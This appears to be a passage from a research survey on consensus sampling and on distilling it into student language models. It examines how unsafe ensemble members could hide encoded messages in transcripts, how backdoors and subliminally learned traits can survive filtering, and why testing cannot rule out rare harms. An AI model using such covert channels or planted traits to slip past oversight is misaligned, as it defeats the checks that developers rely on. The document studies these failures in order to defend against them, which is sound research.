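An adversary can reach about half of this limit. Suppose there are two models, one safe and one unsafe, with s = 1. A hash function assigns every possible answer a digit from 0 to 9, and the safe model's answers to each prompt spread evenly over the ten digits. For each prompt, the unsafe model picks a digit and gives only answers with that digit, each with ten times the safe model's probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is then the safe model's for answers with that digit and zero for all others, so Z is 0.1. Each kept answer carries one digit of the adversary's choice, and the transcript carries about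 410,000 digits, or 1.4 million bits, even though the safe model might have given any of these answers.

The attack requires precise knowledge of the safe model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues expect an adversary without access to the other models to leak far less in practice.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm to the student. If the adversary hides the digits with a secret key so well that no efficient test can detect them, ordinary training cannot pick them up either, because training a student and then testing it is itself an efficient test. An adversary who wants to change the student would instead select answers for their effect on training, such as the tenth of the safe model's answers that lean furthest towards some attitude, and the theorem allows this as well as the code.

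### The missing baseline

By composition and post-processing, the sampler's student can be compared with a student of the safe models. This second student learns from answers that randomly chosen safe models give to the same prompts, with one answer in every R + 1 dropped at random. Then

P(the sampler's student is unsafe) ≤ (R + 1)^N · P(the safe models' student is unsafe).

For a million calls with R = 5, the factor has more than 778,000 digits. Even if the student of the safe models were unsafe with a probability of only 10⁻⁹, the bound would reach 1 after 12 calls. Setting R = 1 does not solve the problem, because the factor is still 2 per call. The unsafe models can then only block answers, but blocking some and passing others still determines which examples the student sees.

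Nobody has bounded the probability on the right-hand side either. The assumption behind r concerns the safe models' answers, so it does not cover a new model that starts from its own pretraining and may generalise differently from those answers. Some harms also fall outside the definition of U. Kalai and colleagues mention social harms that appear only as differences in how a model treats groups of people, which cannot be seen in any single answer.

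The student also can't abstain when models disagree, since it has no other models to consult. If the transcript omits the abstentions, the student gets no training examples for the prompts on which the ensemble disagreed, yet it will answer such prompts from users. Training it on the abstentions as refusals may teach it to refuse similar prompts. In the million-call example, however, 59% of the training examples would then be refusals, and the unsafe models would have some control over which prompts were refused.

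No published experiment seems to distil a consensus sampler that works on whole answers. The closest work is by Narang and colleagues, who trained student models on teachers that apply a consensus rule to each next token. One of their rules takes the median of the probabilities that two fine-tuned models and the original base model assign to each token. This is similar to the median distribution that Kalai and colleagues use to introduce their method, but applied to individual tokens.

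In the simplest experiment, both fine-tuned models had learned to end answers with a joke, and each had learned to begin them with its own code word. The sampler, using the minimum rule, produced the joke in 305 of 320 answers and its student in 301, and neither produced a code word. In another experiment, five of six models had learned harmful medical advice. The sampler, using the median-like rule, gave harmful advice in 5 of 320 answers and its student in 12. The student also produced fewer of the wanted jokes, 203 compared with 251. Narang and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran and judged the two systems may explain part of the gap.

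Counts out of 320 are too small to test a risk of one in a billion. Altabaa and colleagues' theorem about a distilled student bounds only the average error, which could be small even if every error were dangerous.

### Sampling without abstention

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that a system that often declines to answer is of little use. Their variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns an answer. It stores each rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If all R attempts fail, it enters a "trace phase" and shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign, and it returns the candidate with the highest sum.

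Their bound on the risk is

q(U) ≤ R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U),

where μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models and ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. With Z = 0.1 and R = 5, however, (1 − Z)^R is 0.59, and nothing in the theorem keeps ρ(U) small. The same expression is the abstention rate of the original sampler. Whenever the extra term is negligible, the original hardly ever abstains, and whenever the original abstains often, the new bound is weak.

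In the three-model example, the trace phase raises the chance of returning X from about two in a billion with the original sampler to at least 2% with Reliable Consensus Sampling. X reaches the shortlist whenever fewer than two of the five rejected candidates are ordinary answers, and it then wins the final comparison because the unsafe model assigns it a probability of 1. With R = 1, the method returns its only candidate whether or not it passed the check, which amounts to picking a model at random.

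Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups of models. They took the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models on collections of harmful requests, and created the unsafe models by perturbing these probabilities. Their "safe rate" is the share of requests for which the returned answer came from a safe model. The table also gives the share answered by an unsafe model, which is what remains after safe answers and abstentions.

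| Condition | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Original | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

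Reliable Consensus Sampling answers far more requests than the original sampler, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. It also returns more answers from unsafe models in every condition, about twice as many on average. Neither comparison measures harm directly, because an unsafe model can give a harmless answer. The original sampler's theorem does not depend on which model wrote an accepted answer, since a safe model might have written the same one, but answers from the trace phase have already failed the acceptance check.

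There are three further variants. One tosses a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. Another uses scores instead of probabilities, for models that do not reveal their probabilities, which removes the basis of the proof. When there is later evidence that an answer was unsafe, the third variant excludes the model that gave it the highest probability from use on similar prompts. In tests, about 90% of the models it picked out were unsafe. This feedback can improve later transcripts but cannot undo what a student has already learned from the answer.

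In the million-call example, about 590,000 of the answers would come from the trace phase, and the 0.5% limit on unsafe answers in the transcript would no longer hold. Reducing the expected number of trace-phase answers to 0.005 would take 182 attempts per prompt, and with that many the original sampler would almost never abstain either. Cui and colleagues argue that users with ordinary questions need an answer every time, but someone building a training set doesn't, because they can replace any prompt the sampler declines.

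## How closely the student must match the sampler

A bound on the sampler's unsafe answers carries over to an inexact student only if the student's closeness to the sampler limits the student's risk. Suppose a consensus sampler's kept answers are unsafe with probability at most 10⁻⁸ on some prompt, as in the million-call example. Even if the student scores very well by most trainers' standards on the usual measures of imitation, its risk could still be about 100,000 to a million times higher than that bound.

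### From a distance to a risk

Each possible answer is either unsafe or safe. The sampler gives an unsafe answer with probability a = 10⁻⁸, and the student does so with some probability b. Whether an answer is unsafe depends only on the answer, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between these two-outcome distributions is at most the divergence between the full ones. The largest b that the two-outcome calculation allows is therefore a valid upper bound on the student's probability of giving an unsafe answer.

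If the total variation distance is 0.01, b can exceed a by at most 0.01. A student reaches this limit if it copies the sampler 99% of the time and gives an unsafe answer the other 1%.

The KL divergence from sampler to student averages over the sampler's answers:

a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Because a is so small, the first term is negligible and the second is almost exactly −ln(1 − b). Setting the second term to 0.01 nats (units of the natural logarithm) gives b = 1 − e^(−0.01), or 0.00995. Pinsker's inequality, the standard way to bound total variation distance using KL divergence, would give a looser bound of 0.07 because it holds for events of every probability.

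The KL divergence from student to sampler averages over the student's answers:

b · ln(b/a) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Here the logarithm of b/a is weighted by b, so it matters. At b = 0.00096, the first term is 0.0110 and the second is −0.0010, which sum to 0.01, so the student's risk can be about one in a thousand.

A ratio bound limits b directly. If no answer is more than twice as likely to come from the student as from the sampler, b is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

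| Measure of closeness | Highest student risk at a distance of 0.01 | Distance that guarantees a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| KL from sampler to student | 0.00995 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats |
| KL from student to sampler | 0.00096 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ nats |
| Maximum divergence from student to sampler | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.69 nats (a factor of 2) |

The first three measures would have to fall to a few billionths, while a ratio bound can be as loose as a factor of 2. Of those three, only the second kind of KL divergence gives a tighter limit on the student when the sampler produces the event less often, and the limit tightens slowly. If the sampler would write a protected passage with probability 2^−400, a student within 0.01 nats of the sampler by that measure could still recite it about once in 27,000 answers.

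The event bound that Vyas and colleagues prove for KL divergence is little help here. It includes a slack term equal to the probability that the log-ratio is far from its average. That probability would also have to be about 10⁻⁸, which is as hard to establish as the risk itself.

### What the training loss penalises

A student trained on a transcript minimises the average of −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gives to each answer y in the transcript. Apart from a constant, this average estimates the KL divergence from sampler to student. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, this direction of the divergence penalises a student for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. It penalises the student very little for placing probability where the sampler has almost none.

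Putting probability on unsafe answers raises the student's loss only because probabilities must add up to 1. If the student gives unsafe answers probability b, its other answers share 1 − b, which adds −ln(1 − b), or about b, to the loss. Raising b 100,000-fold, from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001, therefore adds about 0.001 nats per answer. If the student's ordinary loss is 0.3 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a loss of 150 nats, and the increase in b adds less than 0.001% to that.

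The training steps have the same weakness. At each position, the loss raises the score of the token in the transcript and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. This downward push shrinks as the token's probability falls, and it is weak long before that probability reaches 10⁻⁸.

The other direction of KL is the usual loss in on-policy distillation, where the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* calls this loss "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is probably good by the teacher's standards. This is right about typical answers, but at 0.01 nats, one answer in a thousand can still be one the sampler would almost never give. The loss cannot penalise such an answer until the student happens to write it.

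On-policy distillation also needs more than a transcript of the sampler's answers. If a consensus sampler works on whole answers, its next-token probabilities are hard to compute because they require a sum over every possible continuation. A trainer could instead grade each complete answer from the student by the average of the s smallest probabilities that the ensemble's models assign to it. The normalising constant Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the trainer could compare answers without it. But the grades would carry information from the unsafe models, and the sampler's leakage bound does not limit this information because it covers only returned answers.

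### Errors add up over an answer

Language models choose one token at a time, so the KL divergence between two models' answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If a student's divergence from the sampler averages 0.001 nats per token, the total over a 500-token answer is 0.5 nats. With KL measured from sampler to student, this permits a risk of up to 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

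Suppose that at every token the student has one chance in a thousand of starting an unsafe continuation that the sampler would never begin. It gets through 500 tokens without doing so only 61% of the time. The divergence is averaged only over texts that the sampler produces, so whatever the student writes after starting such a continuation adds nothing to it. Thinking Machines Lab describes a related practical problem in which a student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, reaches a situation that its training examples did not cover, and may then drift further and further away.

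In the other direction, 0.5 nats allows a risk of about 3.5%. Ratio bounds also multiply across tokens. A factor of 1.1 per token becomes about 5 × 10^20 over 500 tokens. To keep the factor for the whole 500-token answer at 2, the student must stay within 0.14% of the sampler's probability at every token.

These limits apply to what can be proved from closeness alone. Most of a student's departures from its teacher are probably harmless changes of wording, and its actual risk may be far below 39%. But the distance does not distinguish a student that prefers different synonyms from one that occasionally writes malware.

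### Average prompts and chosen prompts

The distance discussed so far is for one prompt. Training and evaluation measure its average over many prompts, whereas the theorem of Kalai and colleagues holds for every fixed prompt and every unsafe set. A student with an average total variation distance of 0.01 from the sampler could match it perfectly on 99% of prompts and give an unsafe answer every time on the remaining 1%.

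A bound on the average KL divergence limits complete failure a little more tightly. If the divergence from sampler to student averages 0.01 nats, the student can be unsafe 99% of the time on about one prompt in 460. If the divergence from student to sampler has the same average, the student can be unsafe every time on about one prompt in 1,840. The rarity of these prompts protects only users who ask ordinary questions, because someone who finds one can send it as often as they like.

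An attacker may, for example, give a model a backdoor by training it to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Kalai and colleagues point out that the sampler remains safe on such a prompt as long as s of its n models are safe on it, so the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of them. A transcript of ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain the trigger. A student that started from a pretrained model with the backdoor could therefore keep it and still have a very small measured distance from the sampler.

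### How closely students match in practice

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that students of image classifiers often differ considerably from their teachers. The best student of a five-network ensemble chose the ensemble's label on 86% of test photographs. A student with the same architecture as a single teacher agreed with it on about 77%, and the KL divergence was 0.84. That student could in principle have matched its teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but training did not find that solution. A student reached nearly 100% agreement on its training data when it started three-eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights, but not when it started a quarter of the way.

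Recent language models show a similar pattern. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) reports results for seven student–teacher pairs in which the student trained on its own samples. Two teachers were copies of the student given further reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models. The table gives the KL divergence per token from student to teacher at the start of training and at its lowest point, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. The last column applies the calculation above to a 500-token answer and a teacher with a risk of 10⁻⁸.

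| Student | Teacher | KL at start | Lowest KL | Risk allowed over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Same model, further trained | 0.120 | 0.001 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B, further trained | 0.263 | 0.092 | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 100% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Same model, further trained | 0.455 | 0.017 | 50% |
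| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 100% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 100% |

With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early. Initial distance does not explain this, because the teacher that began furthest away, at 0.455, ended second closest. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, training can recover a teacher whose weights are near enough to the student's. Their result suggests starting the student from a model closely related to those in the ensemble, as Narang and colleagues did when they distilled their sampler into a fresh copy of the base model.

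Even the best of these figures is weak evidence about rare harms. The loss covers only the 16 tokens that the student considers most likely at each position, so it has no term for an unsafe token ranked seventeenth. Each run also used only 12,800 answers from the student, so a behaviour that appeared in one answer in 100,000 would probably never have come up.

A student can also be close to its teacher on average and still disagree with it at many positions. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that before training, a student and its teacher preferred different next tokens at 13.9% of positions. On the same texts, training resolved about 35.5% of these disagreements and created new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number, leaving disagreement at nearly 11% of positions. Before training, a fifth of the positions contributed 94% of the loss.

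Even after more successful runs, the student still differs from its teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which the share of top-ranked tokens common to student and teacher rose from about 72% to 91%. These common tokens held 97% to 99% of the probability, which left 1% to 3% on other tokens at each position. That remainder is over a million times the sampler's risk for a whole answer. The teacher also became less useful as answers grew longer. It raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over from the student after 1,000 tokens, but by only two points when it took over after 16,000.

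Speculative decoding gives a direct measurement of total variation. A small draft model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or replaces them, so the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. The probability of acceptance is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. In *TVP*, Sharma (2026) trained drafters for a 14-billion-parameter model. Where the next token was nearly certain under the large model, the best drafters had an acceptance rate of about 0.88, which is a distance of about 0.12. Where it was moderately uncertain, the rate was about 0.48. Drafters are much smaller than most students and must predict several tokens ahead, so a full student should match more closely.

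The same experiments show that improving one measure can worsen another. On the easiest positions, a drafter trained on KL divergence had a KL of 0.46 from the large model and an acceptance rate of 0.82. A drafter trained on total variation had a worse KL, 0.79, but a better acceptance rate, 0.88.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. Rounding a model's weights to between 8 and 5 bits produced a divergence from the original of roughly 0.001 to 0.25 nats per token, and rounding to 4 bits typically produced 0.108. The best student in the table is about as close to its teacher as a lightly compressed copy is to its original. By Felicio's conversion, a divergence of 0.001 nats still changes the most likely token at roughly 0.4% to 1.8% of positions, or two to nine tokens in every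 500.

Good test scores cannot replace these measurements. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation improved language models but left them quite unlike their teachers, and agreement with the teacher correlated only weakly with performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong link between agreement and performance for students trained on small datasets, but their agreement was still below 100%.

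### Why testing cannot close the gap

A developer might skip the distances and simply test the student. If its risk on a prompt is 10⁻⁸, the probability of seeing no unsafe answer in n independent samples is (1 − 10⁻⁸)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is lower, this probability must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(20) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million.

At 500 tokens per answer, the test takes 150 billion tokens for a single prompt. A student whose true risk is a tenth of the target still has a 26% chance of producing an unsafe answer during the test. If it produces one, the developer would need about 474 million samples in total to reach the same conclusion.

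Spreading the samples over many prompts tests only the average risk. The average can be 10⁻⁸ even if one prompt in 100 million always causes a failure, and an attacker may know which one.

The tester must also recognise every unsafe answer, which is impossible for the hidden messages that motivated consensus sampling. Comparing the student's probability for each answer with the ensemble's would avoid the need to judge the answer, but it would not reduce the number of samples needed, because the tester has to draw an answer before checking whether the student makes it too likely.

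### Why a private student needs no match

None of these distances matters for a differentially private student, because its guarantee follows from the bound on the transcript by post-processing. A safety bound, by contrast, concerns which answers a model gives, so it can extend to the student only through some relation between the student's answers and the sampler's.

In the first PATE experiments, the accuracy figures for handwritten digits imply that the student disagreed with the noisy vote on at least 4.8% of the test images. A mismatch that large would make a safety bound of 10⁻⁸ useless, but it did not affect the student's ε.

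Matching the sampler more closely can even weaken the privacy guarantee. On-policy distillation queries the teachers again for every answer the student generates, and their exact probabilities contain no noise. To keep the guarantee, the owner would also have to add noise to those probabilities and count every query towards the total ε.

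## What a student can learn from harmless answers

In the million-call example, a consensus sampler's transcript contains an unsafe answer with probability at most 0.5%. But a student can pick up unwanted behaviour even when every answer in the transcript is harmless. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that have no visible connection to that trait.

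### Number sequences from a cat-loving teacher

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Later work has mostly kept their basic design:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues short lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
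3. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher trains on the remaining answers, often 10,000 of them. It never sees the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

In one run in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the student named cats 87% of the time after training on 25,800 sequences. As a control, researchers train another student on sequences from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the control student's internal activity barely shifted in the direction associated with the trait, while the other students' activity shifted strongly.

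Cloud and colleagues also trained students on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, one with harmful aims or attitudes. According to Nature Asia, these students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Nature Asia's English summary gives two of the study's limits: transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and most of the traits were very simple.

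A filter that checks each answer's content cannot stop a student from learning the teacher's trait, because a neutral teacher could have written any of the number sequences that pass. The trait is in how often different numbers appear, and even there it is hard to detect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish control sequences from those of a teacher that prefers pandas. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5.

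### Why one small step transfers the trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised case. The teacher and student start with identical weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on some loss L, such as one that falls as the model becomes more likely to name cats. This moves its weights to θ₀ + ηd, where d is the direction in which L falls fastest and η is small. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs.

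Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about ηJd. If the student minimises squared error, its step points along ηJᵀJd, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's direction is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

To first order, imitation never raises L, and it lowers L whenever the teacher's step changed the teacher's outputs on those inputs, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. The same result holds for the usual language-model loss.

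The theorem assumes identical starting weights, a single small step for each model, and a student that learns from the teacher's full outputs. With different starting weights, the difference between the two models' outputs is no longer ηJd, and the overlap can have either sign. Real students take many steps on a filtered sample of answers, so the theorem does not predict how much of a trait they acquire. It also does not cover a consensus sampler, whose outputs do not come from a single model that has moved slightly from θ₀.

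### Findings from 2026

Several groups have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies between models. It is strong in Qwen, present in Gemma, and weak or absent in Ministral and Llama 3.1. The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found transfer only with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, and not when they trained all the weights. Transfer was strongest at intermediate values of the rank, the setting that determines the add-on's size.

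Feng and colleagues overturned the main claim when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. A student with all its weights trained on 25,800 sequences named cats only 3% of the time, but training all the weights on 500,000 distinct sequences transferred the trait strongly too. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights made transfer stronger, although they look like a natural defence.

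Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained and tested with a system prompt naming ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. When tested without a system prompt, the same student did so in 13.0%, close to the baseline of 8.9%. A developer who tests with the wrong prompt could easily miss the trait.

The mechanism is partly understood. Blank and colleagues showed that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along this vector removed more than half of the trait. Preferences for four animals that the researchers could not induce by steering did not transfer either. This account also explains why transfer between different models is weak, since they represent concepts differently. According to *Subliminal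 Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal in the text sits mainly at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that masking those tokens during training removes most of the transfer.

Both skills and preferences can transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters by training on a more skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. With one version of the teacher, accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

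A different base model is therefore a useful but incomplete defence. In phantom transfer, a variant by Draganov and colleagues, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a language model removes every answer that hints at the trait. The trait still passed to students with other base models. Feng and colleagues and two other groups attribute this to faint cues in the text, which people and language models can often find by reading the data closely. A transcript for a general-purpose student would consist of ordinary answers like these, so it could carry such cues too. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models in the number experiment.

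*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, a training method that suppressed a French-language style of answering while keeping much of the student's gain in mathematics. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find and block a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. None of these remedies comes with a bound on how much of the trait remains.

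### A thin signal under the acceptance rule

These experiments show that a rule about individual answers is not enough by itself. The acceptance rule is good at blocking answers that the safe models would almost never give, but not at removing a slight preference among ordinary answers. The experiments do not show that a student trained on a consensus sampler would acquire a bad member's traits, because they used one teacher and a consensus sampler changes the distribution of answers.

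Suppose three models continue number sequences, and s = 2. Two are safe, and the third has a trait that makes it end 55% of its sequences with an even number. The table covers only this feature, and we assume the sequences are otherwise equally likely under all three models.

| Even endings, safe models | Even endings, third model | Random choice of model | Consensus sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 55% | 51.7% | 51.3% |
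| 60% and 40% | 55% | 51.7% | 52.8% |

In the top row, the two smallest probabilities average 0.5 for even endings and 0.475 for odd ones. The sampler accepts 97.5% of candidates and keeps about three-quarters of the tilt that a random choice of model would give. In the bottom row, the safe models lean in opposite directions, so the third model's tilt has the deciding influence, and the sampler amplifies it. Even if the third model ended every sequence with an even number, the sampler in the top row would do so 66.7% of the time, the same rate as a random choice of model. The rule can do little to prevent even endings because the safe models also produce them half the time.

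This signal fits within the leakage bound. With R = 5, the unsafe models may add up to about 2.6 bits per answer. If the third model leans towards even or odd according to a secret bit, each answer in the top row reveals only about 0.0005 bits about it. But the lean is the same in every answer, so the evidence accumulates. If the lean is towards even, 10,000 answers contain about 128 more even endings than an equal split would give, or 2.6 standard deviations, and 500,000 contain about 6,400 more, or 18 standard deviations. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a similar account of training, in which a slight preference signal in the data accumulates as drift in the student. A noisy PATE vote avoids this because its bound limits one record's influence on the whole transcript.

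Selecting answers can be enough to transmit a trait, even if no biased model writes any of them. Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, which starts from existing pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A model with the prompt "You really love owls" scores each pair by how far the prompt shifts it towards the preferred response. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs wrote about owls more often. In the proof of the leakage bound, the unsafe members of a consensus sampler similarly only select among answers that safe models wrote. Their selection is usually weaker than logit-linear selection, which in one dataset kept only the top 5% of the positively scored pairs. The students in that work also learned from comparisons instead of single answers.

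The closest test of a consensus method was encouraging. Narang and colleagues trained two teachers from the same base model, one with a hidden preference for pandas and one for eagles, both acquired from number sequences. They then trained a student to imitate their median-like rule, which also takes the base model's probabilities into account. The student named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers and eagles in 352 of 1,800. The base model's counts were 92 and 357, and differences this small could easily be chance.

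The result may not extend to the sampler of Kalai and colleagues, which has no base model to fall back on. In the same setting, that sampler rarely abstained, but its own answers showed more of the animal preferences than the token-level rule's answers did.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs three ensemble members with the same base model, only one of which has a system prompt about loving cats. With s = 2 and R = 5, researchers would compare four kinds of student:

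| Training answers | What the student shows |
|---|---|
| The cat-loving member alone | Whether the trait transfers at all in this setup |
| A random member for each answer | How much dilution by the neutral members weakens it |
| The consensus sampler | Whether the acceptance rule weakens it further |
| The consensus sampler with three neutral members | The baseline without the trait |

Each student needs the same number of distinct answers, because an ensemble that abstains more often would otherwise give its student less data. Running the test with 25,800 and 500,000 answers would show whether a weak signal becomes effective as it accumulates. The researchers should draw several fresh transcripts for each row, since Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data matters more than the seed for training. They should also train each kind of student once from the members'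 base model and once from a different base model.

A second version would give the ensemble members different base models. The members' outputs would then overlap less, and the sampler might reject nearly all long sequences, so the prompts should ask for only one or two numbers. One student would share its base model with the cat-loving member, and another would share its base model with a neutral member.

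If the student of the random mixture acquires the trait and the sampler's student does not, the acceptance rule has blocked it. If both acquire it, the rule has failed to block a weak signal. If neither does, dilution alone may have removed the trait, and the test needs more data or a stronger teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teacher strength explained 73.8% of the variation in how students of the same model ranked for transfer across 102 small teachers.

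The questions to the student should cover more than cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised a student's preference for a related colour more than for the colour itself. A later round should replace the cat-prompted member with a misaligned one, and then with one that chooses its answers for their effect on training. The cat prompt isn't designed to evade the acceptance rule, so a good result with it would be little evidence of how the rule handles an adversary.

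Choosing a base model would still involve a compromise, because a student that shares a base with the ensemble can match the sampler more closely but is also the most exposed to subliminal learning.

### Safety lost while learning to refuse

Harmless answers can also make a student less safe without carrying any trait from the teacher. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three open models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They trained these students on answers from the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 such requests in ten languages. They then tested each model on a separate set of 3,150 requests, including some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

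| Student | Before training | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent across several runs, but the increase for Llama was not statistically significant. LoRA did not cause the increases, since Gemma reached 19.8% when Zhang and colleagues trained all its weights.

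They suspect that the students lost some of their earlier safety training and that the teacher's more nuanced answers made it harder for them to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. A language model classed 33.1% of the training answers as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history, and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma still became less safe. All three students' scores in school mathematics also fell, by four to nine percentage points.

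The transcript may not have been completely clean, because o1-mini sometimes gives unsafe answers. But the Gemma student became about seven times as likely as its teacher to give unsafe answers. The teacher and students came from different model families, so the simplest defence against subliminal learning, choosing a different base model, would not have prevented this failure.

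## Two ways to prove something about the student itself

A student can still have a proven guarantee in two situations. First, if its teacher comes from differentially private training on suitable data, a theorem by Cohen limits copying by anything built from that teacher, including the student. Second, if the ensemble keeps running, it can check each of the student's answers before a user sees it. The sampler's bounds on copying and unsafe answers then hold again, with a factor the operator can choose.

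### Copying in a clean room

Engineers who want to build a compatible product without copying the original sometimes use a clean room. The design team receives a description of what the original does but never sees the original. Any resemblance is then independent creation, which copyright law allows.

Cohen turns this idea into a condition on training. A user is any algorithm that can query a model any number of times, may have outside knowledge, and outputs one work. For each copyrighted work C, the definition compares the real world, where the provider trains the model on the full dataset D, with a clean room, where the provider removes C and everything derived from it before training in the same way on the rest.

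A user is β-blameless if, in the clean room for every C, the user's output has probability at most β of being substantially similar to C or to any copyrighted work from which nothing in D stems. This must hold whatever outside knowledge the user has. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a copyrighted work in the real world with probability at most κ.

Near access-freeness covers only one answer to one prompt, whereas Cohen's condition covers the user's finished work after any number of prompts, so it already accounts for composition. Cohen's condition also excludes the tainted algorithms that near access-freeness permits, provided that enough ideas can be expressed in many dissimilar ways. A tainted algorithm lets the same user copy from any dataset, including one whose works express their ideas in ways this user would rarely come up with in the clean room. With that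 dataset, the user is blameless but still copies, which violates the condition.

### The theorem

Cohen calls a dataset golden if at most one of its items stems from any given copyrighted work. It may contain one parody of a famous album cover but not two, while any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa* are acceptable because copyright does not protect that painting. Let N_D be the number of copyrighted works from which some item in D stems. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and D is golden, then training is (κ, β)-clean whenever

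κ ≥ (e^ε · N_D + 1) · β + N_D · δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. If nothing in D stems from a work, the clean room for that work removes nothing and is identical to the real world. A blameless user therefore copies any of these works with total probability at most β.
2. If an item in D does stem from a work C, there is only one such item, so the clean-room dataset is D with one record removed. The user's output is post-processing of the trained model. By differential privacy, the user copies C with probability at most e^ε · β + δ.
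3. Adding up the second bound over all N_D works, plus the β from the first step, gives the theorem.

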